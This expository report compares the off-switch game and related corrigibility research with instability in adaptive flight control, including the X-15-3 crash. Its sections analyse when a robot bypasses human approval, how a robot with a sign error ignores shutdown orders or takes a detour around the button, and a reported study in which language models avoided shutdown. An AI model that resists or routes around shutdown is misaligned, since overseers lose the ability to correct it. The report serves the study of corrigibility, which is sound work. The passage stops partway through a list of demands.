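# When Wrong Priors and Human Models Break an AI's Deference: A Comparison with Instability in Adaptive Control

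## The two problems and the terms they use

In AI safety research, deference means letting a human decide whether a machine's proposed action goes ahead, including letting the human switch the machine off. Adaptive control is an older branch of engineering that studies controllers that use measurements to change their own parameters while they run. Although their terms differ, both fields have theorems of the same general kind, in which a machine given a model of the right form behaves well even when some of the model's details are left blank.

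The first problem concerns deference. For example, a robot that manages a household's affairs plans to sell the owner's old car. It estimates an 80 percent chance that the owner would be glad. It can sell the car now, drop the plan by shutting itself down, or announce the plan and wait while the owner decides whether to press the off switch.

The second case happened. The X-15, a NASA rocket plane, made nearly 200 successful flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an autopilot called the MH-96 that retuned itself in flight. According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the MH-96 monitored the frequencies at which engineers expected instability to begin. It raised its gains (the factors by which it multiplied an error to get a correction) when it detected no sign of instability, and lowered them when it did. Pilots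 generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains.

On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 entered uncontrolled flight at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a paper in NASA's archive. The pilot, Michael Adams, died. Dydek and colleagues later rebuilt the flight in simulation. When they cut the effectiveness of one control surface by 80 percent, the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, dived and spun. The simulation did not reproduce everything that was recorded, since the real pilot recovered from the spin and the simulated controller could not, so it offers only a possible explanation of the crash. The crash did not refute a theorem, because general stability proofs for adaptive controllers arrived only at the end of the 1970s.

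### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the first kind of case simply enough to solve. It addresses the worry that a machine with a fixed objective cannot achieve it while switched off, and so has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation.

The model needs a measure of how good an outcome is for the human. Economists call such a number a utility. Write U for the utility, to the human, of the action the robot has in mind, and count the robot being off as zero. A sale that pleases the owner might have U = +10, and one the owner would regret U = −10. By design the robot aims at the human's utility and has no separate interest of its own, but it does not know U. The human has a sense of U and cannot simply write it down for the robot. The robot moves first, and the human has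 a say only if the robot proposes:

| Robot's move | Human would allow | Human would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Proposing gives the human a chance to replace a negative U with zero. It also gives the human a chance to replace a positive U with zero by mistake, so its worth depends on how the human decides. The robot's assumption about that is its human model. A perfectly rational human allows the action whenever U is zero or more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a noisily rational human, who usually picks the better option and errs more often when little is at stake. This human allows the action with probability

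1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The parameter β sets how error-prone the person is. At β = 0 the person never errs, and as β grows without limit, the person's decision approaches a 50 percent chance of either choice. With β = 5, a person allows an action worth +10 about 88 percent of the time and one worth +1 only 55 percent of the time. As an extreme example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, a passenger who should not be given an off switch.

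In the car sale, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, and the owner's β is 5. Selling at once is worth 6 on average. The robot does better to propose the sale, which is worth about 6.8 because the owner will block most bad sales and few good ones.

### Two ways for a belief to be wrong

The 80 and 20 percent are the robot's prior, the probabilities it holds before seeing evidence. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly use a bell curve over all values of U, but this example uses two values to make the arithmetic easier.) The owner's answer is evidence. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. These rescaled probabilities are the posterior.

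With β = 5, the owner presses the switch 12 percent of the time when the sale is good and 88 percent of the time when it is bad. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.8 × 0.12 for a good sale and 0.2 × 0.88 for a bad one, so after rescaling, a press lowers the chance that the sale is good from 80 percent to 35 percent. If the robot's human model has β = 50 instead, a press lowers it only to 77 percent, because a person that erratic would block a good sale nearly half the time. A press ends the game, but the robot has to use the same human model beforehand to estimate what the owner's answer will be worth.

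Misspecification is a model error that either excludes the truth from the possibilities considered or gives it a badly wrong probability. Evidence affects these two errors very differently.

In the first case, the prior weight is wrong: the sale is bad, but the robot starts 99.9 percent sure that it is good, which is odds of 999 to 1. Suppose that, unlike in the one-shot game, the owner answers repeatedly, with independent errors and β = 5. Each refusal multiplies the odds by about 0.135, so they are 2.5 to 1 in favour of the sale after three refusals and roughly 3 to 1 against it after four. Four refusals are therefore enough to overcome this prior if the robot has a correct human model and keeps asking.

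If the robot's prior contains only U = +10 and U = +2, while the truth is still −10, each refusal shifts belief towards +2, because refusals are more likely at +2 than at +10. No number of refusals can raise the probability of −10, because it started at zero and updating only multiplies it. After a hundred refusals, the robot is almost certain that the sale is mildly good and that the owner has made a long run of mistakes. This is the missing hypothesis problem, and further refusals only make the robot more confident in the wrong value.

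The distinction between the two is less clear in practice than in the arithmetic. Evidence can in principle correct a probability of one in a billion, but not in a game that allows only one answer. Models of humans can also be wrong in both ways. The robot may have the wrong value of β, or it may face someone who panics and makes more errors when the stakes are high, whom no value of β describes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification to future work.

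### An autopilot in one equation

Control engineers call the physical system that a controller acts on the plant. Lavretsky (2024), in *Adaptive Control*, introduces the subject with a rolling aircraft, about the simplest plant there is:

dp/dt = a·p + b·u.

Here p is the roll rate and u is the position of the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft. The constant a describes damping and b describes how effective the ailerons are, and the designer knows neither value. The plant is first-order, meaning that one quantity and its rate of change describe it completely.

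Feedback means measuring p and using the measurement to set u. The controller sets u = k₁·p + k₂·r, where r is the pilot's stick command and k₁ and k₂ are adjustable gains. A reference model specifies how the aircraft ought to respond to the stick, and the tracking error e is the actual roll rate minus the rate in the reference model. Lavretsky works through an equation of this form with a = 1 and b = 3, which without control would run away from rest, and with the reference model

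dp_m/dt = −4·p_m + 4·r.

Anyone who knew a and b could calculate the ideal gains, k₁ = −5/3 and k₂ = 4/3, and the plant would then copy the reference model exactly. The adaptive controller has to find usable gains while flying. Its adaptation law, the rule for changing them, is

dk₁/dt = −γ·p·e and dk₂/dt = −γ·r·e,

where γ is a positive number that sets the speed of adjustment. If the stick and the roll are both to the right and the aircraft rolls faster than the reference model, then p, r and e are all positive. Both gains fall, the ailerons deflect less and the roll slows.

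A controller can track well with the wrong gains. When the pilot holds the stick still, any stable pair of gains that adds up to −1/3 will bring the roll rate to the commanded value. The ideal pair does this, and so does k₁ = −1 with k₂ = 2/3. Once the tracking error is zero, the adaptation law stops changing the gains, so wrong gains remain until the pilot changes the command. To find the right gains, the controller needs persistent excitation, which is input that varies enough, for long enough, to identify every unknown parameter. Lavretsky notes that for linear plants, one sine wave is enough for two parameters. In Lavretsky's simulation, a stick command of 4·sin(3t) brought both the tracking error and the errors in the gains to zero.

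Engineers also typically use sine waves to describe what a plant does to a signal. If the input to a stable linear plant is a sine wave, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, larger or smaller and usually delayed. The ratio of the output's size to the input's is the plant's gain at that frequency, which is a second meaning of "gain". The delay, measured in degrees of a full cycle, is its phase lag. At a lag of 180 degrees, a correction meant to oppose an error arrives half a cycle late and reinforces it. If the gain around the whole loop is also above one, the oscillation grows.

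A stable first-order plant is easier to control because it never lags by more than 90 degrees. But the roll equation omits some of a real aircraft's behaviour, and this omitted behaviour is called unmodeled dynamics. One source is the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces. Dydek and colleagues model the X-15's actuators as second-order oscillators, each of which can add up to 180 degrees of lag at high frequencies.

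### What a stability proof guarantees

Early adaptive rules came without proofs, and some of them could destabilise the plants they were meant to improve. From the 1960s on, researchers rebuilt the subject on a method of the Russian mathematician Alexander Lyapunov. The idea comes from mechanics: if a system keeps losing energy, it must eventually settle. The designer looks for an energy-like quantity that is positive whenever something is wrong and shows that it never increases. For the roll example with b = 3, one such quantity is

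V = e² + (3/γ)·[(k₁ + 5/3)² + (k₂ − 4/3)²],

the squared tracking error plus the squared distance of the gains from their ideal values, suitably scaled. Differentiating V produces several terms that contain the unknown gain errors. The adaptation law makes those terms cancel, and what remains is dV/dt = −8e², which is never positive.

So V cannot grow, and the tracking error and the gains stay bounded. If the stick command is also bounded, a further step shows that the tracking error goes to zero. This holds for any starting gains, even when a and b are unknown. The proof does not show that the gains reach their ideal values, and it gives no useful limit on how rough the response may be before the error settles.

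The proof relies throughout on four assumptions: the plant obeys the first-order equation exactly, a and b are constant, the designer knows the sign of b, and nothing outside disturbs the aircraft. More complicated plants require different assumptions. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) observed that the proofs of their day all required the designer to know the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of integrations between the control input and the output. Leaving one actuator out of the model is enough to make that number wrong.

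Suppose a steady gust adds a constant d to the right-hand side of the roll equation. Then dV/dt becomes −8e² + 2ed, which is positive whenever e lies between zero and d/4, so the stability proof fails. The aircraft can still be stable without the proof, but parameter drift becomes possible, meaning that the adjusted parameters grow slowly in response to an error that adjustment cannot remove. Rohrs and colleagues produced simulations in which instability followed.

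Adaptive control has a distinction similar to the one between a wrong weight and a missing hypothesis. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) separates uncertainty about parameters from "non-parametric" uncertainty, which includes disturbances and unmodeled dynamics. An unknown a or b is like a truth that the prior contains, because some values of a and b fit the aircraft. No values fit an aircraft with actuator lag, so the lag is like a missing hypothesis. Annaswamy and Fradkov do not make this comparison with Bayesian beliefs, and it is loose because the roll controller keeps a single running value for each gain and attaches no probabilities to it.

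Engineers can also use robust control, which does not adapt. *Adaptive Control*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, briefly defines it as the search for a control law that is insensitive to parameter variations. More fully, a robust design guarantees acceptable behaviour for every plant in a stated set, which can include plants with extra lag. Lavretsky prefers adaptation for unknown parameters that are constant or change slowly, and robust control for disturbances, fast changes and unmodeled dynamics. He recommends adding adaptation to a robust baseline controller.

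The off-switch game also has a guarantee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, proposing is never worse for the robot than its other two moves. Their theorem depends on a model of a person, just as the stability proof depends on a model of an aircraft. This report compares what happens to each guarantee when its model is wrong.

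## The case that uncertainty about human wishes makes a machine defer

A machine with a fixed goal gains nothing from an off switch that someone else controls. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists three solutions that don't depend on the human's judgement: make the machine indifferent to shutdown, keep it from learning that shutdown is possible, or make it prefer to be off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rely on uncertainty instead. If a robot is unsure what the human wants, the human's attempt to switch it off is evidence that it was about to make a mistake, so it has a reason to leave the switch working.

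The idea is part of a wider programme led by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-invented the off-switch game. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. Russell expects this uncertainty to make machines "more robust, controllable, and deferential", and the off-switch game turns that expectation into a theorem.

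### When the human is rational

Theorem 1 holds because a rational human stops only the actions with negative U. Proposing an action therefore yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and zero. This is at least U, the value of acting at once, and at least 0, the value of switching off, so proposing does at least as well as either alternative whatever U turns out to be.

The prior has played no part so far. Averaging over a prior, any prior, preserves the inequality:

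E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E[ ] means the average weighted by the robot's probabilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the gap between the two sides Δ, the robot's incentive to defer. If the robot would otherwise act, Δ is the probability of harm times the average size of that harm. If it would otherwise switch itself off, Δ is the probability of a benefit times the average benefit. The incentive is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both.

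This is a strong guarantee, because the robot's prior can be badly wrong without making deference a mistake. Suppose the robot in the car sale has a prior that contains only +10 and +2, but the true value is −10. It sees no harm for the owner to prevent, so it is indifferent between selling and asking. It has no reason to avoid the switch, and if it does ask, a rational owner will stop the sale. The weakness is that the theorem doesn't require an indifferent robot to ask, and even the slightest drawback to asking would lead it to sell without doing so.

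*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for a person named Alice, and thinks every utility between −40 and 60 equally likely. Booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with 60 percent probability and then gains 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is instead 90 percent sure that Alice wants the hotel, with utilities spread evenly between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. Greater confidence shrinks the incentive to ask from 8 to 0.5, but cannot make it negative.

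Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information, which Neth traces to a 1967 proof by I. J. Good. A reasoner who maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by learning something before choosing, as long as getting the information doesn't itself lower utility. A rational human's answer is information of this kind, since it reveals whether U is positive or negative. Neth doubts that real machines will meet Good's conditions, partly because exact Bayesian updating is intractable for large problems.

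But uncertainty alone is not enough to make the robot defer. Suppose it models the human as someone who allows the action with a fixed probability p, whatever U may be. Proposing the action is then worth p·E[U], which can never exceed the larger of E[U] and zero. The robot gains nothing by deferring because the human's decision carries no information about U. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which analyzes human override as a cost to an agent whatever its goal, similarly limits its argument to agents that treat the goal as settled and human intervention as interference with no corrective value.

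Theorem 1 also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and give a counterexample. A person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

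| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, since legacy code can cause only a small loss at worst. The best joint plan therefore includes acting without permission, even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant has the same aims and correct beliefs.

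But Garber and colleagues also extend the case for deference by proving that if the human knows everything the assistant knows, some optimal plan has the assistant always ask, even when neither knows the full state of the world. The same is true if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. In the file example, the assistant would only need to tell the person "legacy" or "modern", and the person could then refuse exactly the two bad combinations, for an average payoff of 2. Partial communication is less dependable, and they construct games in which adding one available message makes the assistant ask less often. They also list assumptions that other researchers have relaxed, including free human feedback, a single round of play and exactly shared payoffs. Carey's counterexamples drop the last of these.

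### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes answer wrongly, and even rare mistakes can stop a confident robot from asking. Neth assumes that Alice's answer has a probability ε of being the opposite of what she really prefers. For the Rob who is 90 percent sure, asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε against 40 for booking, so Rob stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. For the less confident Rob, asking is worth 18 − 26ε against 10, so Rob keeps asking until ε reaches about 31 percent.

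If Alice sometimes answers by mistake, Rob may also have reason to listen to her but not to obey. At an error rate of 2 percent, the confident Rob still has nothing to lose from hearing her answer. But even after a refusal, booking would be worth about 2.8 on average, because Alice would gain 45 if she wants the hotel and lose only 5 if she does not. Rob would therefore book anyway if he were free to choose. As Neth points out, Good's theorem supports a robot that listens. The theorem supports obedience only when the answer is reliable enough to change the robot's decision.

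Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper measures how reliable that has to be. It takes the robot's belief about U to be a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and writes π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The result is

Δ = σ²·E[slope of π] − |μ|·Pr(correction).

A correction is a human decision that overrules the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot would act on its own, and the human corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, the robot would switch itself off, and the human corrects it by allowing it to go ahead.

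The derivation uses a standard identity for bell curves, E[U·π(U)] = μ·E[π] + σ²·E[slope of π]. The left-hand side is the value of proposing. When μ is positive, acting is worth μ, and subtracting it leaves σ²·E[slope of π] − μ·(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability of a press. The negative case works the same way. (The printed proof sketch swaps the two cases, but the final formula is right.)

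The quantity |μ|·Pr(correction) is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random. The other quantity is what it expects to gain because corrections depend on how good the action is. The slope of π measures how much more willing the human becomes to allow an action as the action gets better. If the human's answers track U closely, the slope is steep near U = 0, where U changes sign. For a noisily rational human, the average slope is E[π(1 − π)]/β, which approaches zero as the error parameter β grows. The average slope is also small when the human is almost certain to give one particular answer, because the robot learns little from an answer it can predict. Because of the factor σ², the gain from the same human is larger when the robot is more uncertain about U. At σ = 0 the gain disappears, and the robot defers only to a human it expects never to err.

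The formula can give the robot only a slight incentive to defer, as the car sale shows. The robot's two-value prior had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 8, and the owner's β was 5. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives a gain of 1.90 and a loss of 1.82, so Δ is only 0.08. The incentive was 0.8 with two values. It is smaller here because the bell curve includes many sales worth close to nothing, on which this owner is nearly guessing. If the standard deviation falls to 4 and β stays at 5, the gain drops to 0.55 but the loss only to 1.54. Δ is then about −1, and the robot sells the car without asking the owner.

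Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard some refusals to defer as correct. In their example, a car carrying a toddler has little uncertainty about what it should do (small σ) and its passenger has very poor judgement (large β), so Δ is negative and the car ought to keep driving. The argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning, and they note that it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. The example is persuasive because the car is right both about what to do and about the toddler's judgement. A car with the same certainty and an equally low estimate of a competent adult's judgement would make the same calculation.

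Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait, but past a certain point it reduces the value the robot produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test this in a setting where a designer builds a robot for unknown customers. The designer knows how tastes vary across the customer base, and each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of U. The designer can exaggerate the noise so that the robot gives the estimate less weight and stays unsure. Average value peaks when the robot's uncertainty equals that of a correct Bayesian posterior. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from, because a robot with little idea what the customer wants will often propose the wrong one. They conclude that too much confidence makes a robot hard to correct and too little makes it ineffective.

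### What a wrong belief costs

Bell curves and logistic errors make the algebra tidy but are not essential. Wängberg and colleagues work out the value of all three moves for any prior and any pattern of human error. Rearranged, their result is that the robot should ask rather than act if

Pr(bad) × Pr(refusal if bad) × average harm

is greater than

Pr(good) × Pr(refusal if good) × average benefit.

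In words, the harm that correct refusals prevent has to outweigh the benefit that mistaken refusals destroy.

None of these papers contains the following example, which is a simplified car sale made up to show the cost of a wrong belief. U is +10 with probability q and −10 otherwise, and the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e in either case. Acting is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 10(2q − 1).

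Proposing earns 10 when the sale is good and the owner allows it, and loses 10 when the sale is bad and the owner allows it by mistake:

10q(1 − e) − 10(1 − q)e = 10(q − e).

Proposing beats acting when 1 − q is greater than e. In other words, the robot asks if it thinks itself more likely to be wrong than the owner. (It must also prefer asking to switching off, which requires q to exceed e.)

The robot's beliefs may now differ from the truth. We can read the true q as the share of good sales among the many households that use such a robot. In each row, the robot picks the move with the higher of its two estimated values, and the household gets that move's true value.

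| Robot believes | Truth | Estimated value: act, propose | True value: act, propose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.95, e = 0.1 | q = 0.6, e = 0.1 | 9, 8.5 | 2, 5 | Acts, loses 3 |
| q = 0.8, e = 0.3 | q = 0.8, e = 0.05 | 6, 5 | 6, 7.5 | Acts, loses 1.5 |
| q = 0.9, e = 0 | q = 0.9, e = 0.3 | 8, 9 | 8, 6 | Proposes, loses 2 |

An overconfident prior causes the largest loss here. The robot thinks it makes half as many mistakes as the owner, when it actually makes four times as many. In the middle row, its prior is exactly right and its opinion of the owner is too low, but it behaves the same way. We therefore can't tell which fault a robot has just from seeing it bypass its owner.

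In the last row, the robot errs by trusting and obeying an owner who blocks nearly a third of the good sales. This loses more payoff than the middle row, though many people would prefer it because the owner stays in charge. Garber and colleagues give a reason to take that preference seriously: a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about, so avoiding shutdown can be worrying even when it maximises the payoff.

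A mistaken belief causes a loss only if it puts the robot on the wrong side of the threshold. The loss is then 10 × |1 − q − e|, calculated at the true values. A robot that believes q is 0.85 when it is really 0.6, facing an owner with e = 0.1, is wrong by 25 percentage points but still asks, so it loses nothing. If it believed q was 0.91, it would stop asking and lose 3 per sale. The argument from uncertainty therefore holds despite large errors until the belief crosses the threshold, where the loss jumps from zero to its full amount.

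The robot should tolerate more human error when a bad action does much more harm than a good one does good. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one does 100 worth of harm, and the robot is 95 percent sure the action is good. With equal stakes it would ignore anybody who errs more than 5 percent of the time. With these stakes it asks anybody who errs less than about 34 percent of the time, because correctly refusing a bad action prevents so much harm. This favours deference where it seems most needed, in decisions that could go catastrophically wrong. But the robot must know that the catastrophe is possible and give it a reasonable probability.

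### When the robot learns preferences from data

The original game doesn't specify where the robot's uncertainty comes from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) derives it from a learning problem. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. Here the human sends a list of comparisons between recipes. In the paper's running example, a risotto, one comparison is that 6.5 units of butter are better than 3.5. The robot fits a probability distribution over possible taste functions to these comparisons. It then has a new recipe, and can impose it, keep the old one or leave the choice to the human.

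The human in this game is boundedly rational, meaning rational within the limits of human cognition. In practice this person is much like the noisily rational human, because random noise blurs each comparison. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is always optimal for an uncertain robot with a rational human, and never optimal for a certain robot with a boundedly rational one. If the robot is uncertain and the human boundedly rational, whether deferring is optimal depends on the numbers. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to a fallible person but does not guarantee it. They add that a certain robot will bypass a fallible human even when the robot is mistaken.

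They also consider the case where communication reduces the human's payoff, which breaks the tie in Theorem 1. If messages reduce it at all, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise a robot for asking.

Benavoli and colleagues tested four inference methods in 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy comparisons from it, and gave these to robots that used the different methods. One method kept only the most probable utility function, which they treat as equivalent to training an ordinary neural network, and the robot that used it never deferred. The other three methods kept an approximate measure of uncertainty and led to similar decisions, so a crude approximation may be good enough. But the simulated humans made the kind of errors that the robots' model of humans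 assumed, so the simulations do not show what happens when that model is wrong.

The robot can go wrong by asking a question with no good answer. A follow-up by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, considers a rational person with two values that can conflict, such as comfort and cost. Some pairs of options are then incomparable because each is better in one respect. If the robot insists on a choice, the person may weigh the two values slightly differently each time and reverse an earlier answer. The robot mistakes these reversals for errors. In the terms of the car sale, it will overestimate e and may stop asking a person whose judgement is sound. Benavoli and colleagues recommend allowing people to answer that they cannot compare two options. They prove that, with that answer available, neither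 acting nor doing nothing beats deferring to a rational person.

All of these results depend on the prior. In the signalling game, robot and human both know the prior from which nature draws the human's tastes. Benavoli and colleagues think this assumption is unlikely to hold in real applications, and they leave open how far their results depend on it. They also ask whether designers could use what they know about people to build priors that favour deferring, especially when the stakes are high. In the car sale, the designer would deliberately set the believed q low enough for 1 − q to exceed e, which would require a good estimate of e. Where the robot's judgement is better than the owner's, this caution would leave the household worse off at every sale.

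## The case that a wrong model removes the reason to obey

The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a human and a robot share a payoff that only the human knows. The robot leaves the off switch alone because of what it believes about the human, and a faulty design can make those beliefs wrong. This is the central objection in Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). Carey argues that a shutdown button exists for cases where all other assurances have failed, for instance because the machine is already ignoring its operators, so it should work even if the designers got the prior or the reward model wrong.

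### A robot with a sign error

In Carey's games the human gives orders, and the robot hears each order before deciding whether to follow it. The payoff depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the human knows. In the first game the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth

2 − 52θ,

which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The robot tries to work out θ from the orders. It assumes that the human orders the best action except in a small fraction ε of cases, below 1 percent, when the human orders an action at random. With the correct formula this works well: an order to take the safe action makes the robot almost certain that θ is 1, and it complies.

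But the designers may have made a mistake. The robot has the correct formula with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it has 2 + 52θ, where a plus sign has replaced the minus, and it does not know that its formula could be wrong. The risky action is worth 2 or 54 by the faulty formula, both better than 1. The faulty robot therefore takes the risky action whatever the human orders and whatever it believes about θ. In 5 percent of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50.

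Those games contribute −2.5 to the expected value. Since nobody can earn more than 2, the other 95 percent of games cannot make up the loss. Even if the human gives the best order every time, the average is −1.05.

Carey then adds an off switch. The risky action now takes two steps, and between them the robot passes through a "button state", where the human can order it to shut down, which has a payoff of 0. The faulty robot compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on, so the switch doesn't change its behavior.

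A hard override, which shuts the robot down regardless of its learned model, helps. In one simple strategy, the human orders the safe action first and shutdown second. A correct robot follows the first order and earns 1. A faulty robot ignores it, reaches the button state and stops there with 0, so the strategy averages 0.9. A human who orders the risky action whenever θ is 0 would average 1.45, which is 2.5 more than the same human gets without the override.

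The size of the benefit depends on Carey's choice of numbers. If fewer than about 6 percent of robots had the sign error, even robots without an override would be worth having on average. The override still raises the average value at any error rate above zero, because the human in these games can always give the right order.

### Ways around the button

An override is useful only if the robot reaches a state where the human can trigger it. Carey next adds a detour that leads to the same risky payoff without passing through the button state. The robots in these four games all have the hard override and know they have it.

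| Rules | What the faulty robot does | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| The detour is free | Takes the detour | Negative |
| The detour is free, and the robot gets 100 for shutting down | Shuts itself down, as the correct robot also does | 0 |
| Shutting down pays what the robot expects from carrying on, and the detour costs 0.01 | Passes the button and stops when ordered | 0.9 with the simple strategy |
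| The same payment, but the detour earns 0.01 | Takes the detour | Negative |

When the detour carries no penalty, the faulty robot has only a slight reason to take it. It believes the risky action is good for the human, so it expects a shutdown order only by mistake. If ε is 0.4 percent and one random order in four is a shutdown order, the robot expects an accidental shutdown once in a thousand games. It values carrying on at 28 on average, so passing the button lowers its expected value by about 0.03. By this arithmetic, which is not Carey's, the robot would stay within reach of the switch if the detour carried a penalty even slightly above that. A robot that had learned to expect frequent shutdown orders would accept a much larger penalty to avoid them.

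The reward of 100 fails because it makes correct robots turn themselves off as well as faulty ones, and the human gets nothing from a robot that always turns itself off. Carey tries only that figure, but no other reward would work in this game either. The faulty robot values carrying on at 2 or more, so a reward below 2 would not get it to turn itself off. Any reward above 2 is more than the correct robot can earn by working, so that robot would turn itself off too.

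Utility indifference, proposed by Stuart Armstrong, sets the reward for shutting down more carefully. The reward equals what the robot itself would expect to get by continuing, so the robot should neither seek nor avoid shutdown. In Carey's version, which he calls very naive, the robot can collect this reward only after reaching the button state. Even a tiny gain from avoiding that state is then enough to make the robot take the detour around it. Carey considers such a gain as realistic as a loss, since the robot might find another use for the shutdown mechanism's hardware or computing power.

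The designers could instead keep the robot exactly indifferent at all times, but then its preferences would often not determine its actions. They could break ties in the human's favour, but the robot would then defer whenever it could shut down, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unsolved.

### Why no order corrects the robot

These results do not contradict the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which assumes a perfectly rational human. Carey's faulty robot expects no harm that an order could prevent, so even rare human mistakes give it a reason to ignore orders. Carey also considers a more general theorem by Smitha Milli and colleagues, which shows that a robot with a correct posterior does no harm on average when it departs from orders, but the faulty robot's posterior is wrong and will not converge on the truth. Both theorems also assume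 a robot that is trying to maximise the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes building such a robot as a difficult open problem.

Suppose θ is 1 and the faulty robot, in the button state, receives an order to shut down. By its formula, carrying on is best for both values of θ, so the order is equally unlikely under both and can only be a random mistake. The robot therefore still assigns each value of θ a 50 percent probability, and a second order wouldn't change that. It is uncertain only about whether carrying on is worth 2 or 54, and its hypotheses leave out the true value, −50.

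A small prior probability on the correct formula could be enough to make the faulty robot obey. Suppose ε is 0.6 percent. In the simpler game without the detour, a shutdown order then has a one-in-500 chance under the faulty formula but is almost certain under the correct formula with θ = 1. A single order would make the robot stop if its prior for the correct formula were above about 0.2 percent. (This calculation is also not Carey's.) But designers who thought of including the correct formula would probably have noticed the wrong sign, so the prior has to cover mistakes they have not thought of.

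Carey answers that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will use approximations. These would have to be free of bugs and let the robot learn every important parameter in any future situation where its values might be wrong. A wrong prior or a wrong discount rate (the weight the robot gives to later rewards) could cause the same trouble as a wrong sign. Carey also argues that a trial period, in which the robot obeys while checking its model of the human, would miss some errors.

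Some part of the robot still has to work, and Carey wants that part to be a small shutdown module that can override everything else and is simple enough for engineers to verify. Even if the prior, the reward function or the list of available actions is wrong, the robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such systems within CIRL.

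In a comment on Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Adam Gleave points out that any safety method can fail if its designers implement it wrongly. He adds that some methods are more fragile than others and that, as far as he knows, the creators of CIRL never believed that it solved Carey's case. The objection therefore applies only to the claim that uncertainty can replace an off switch, which is the claim Carey set out to attack.

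Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the argument that a shutdown request is evidence of danger. Thorstad argues that to show catastrophe is likely, critics must therefore give reasons to expect agents to be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. Carey assumes such confusion by building in a sign error, and the games don't measure how common such errors are.

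Experiments on language models give only indirect evidence. Thorstad reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models, all now superseded, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When a team at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared, as it did when the team gave a reason for the shutdown. Clearer orders can therefore change what these models do, as Thorstad's argument predicts. No experiment tested a model with a built-in error like the wrong sign, which would make even the clearest order uninformative.

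### Four demands on a correctable machine

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already set a standard for machines of this kind. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. Carey tests the games against four of their demands:

1. The machine should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button. The faulty robot without the override does not.
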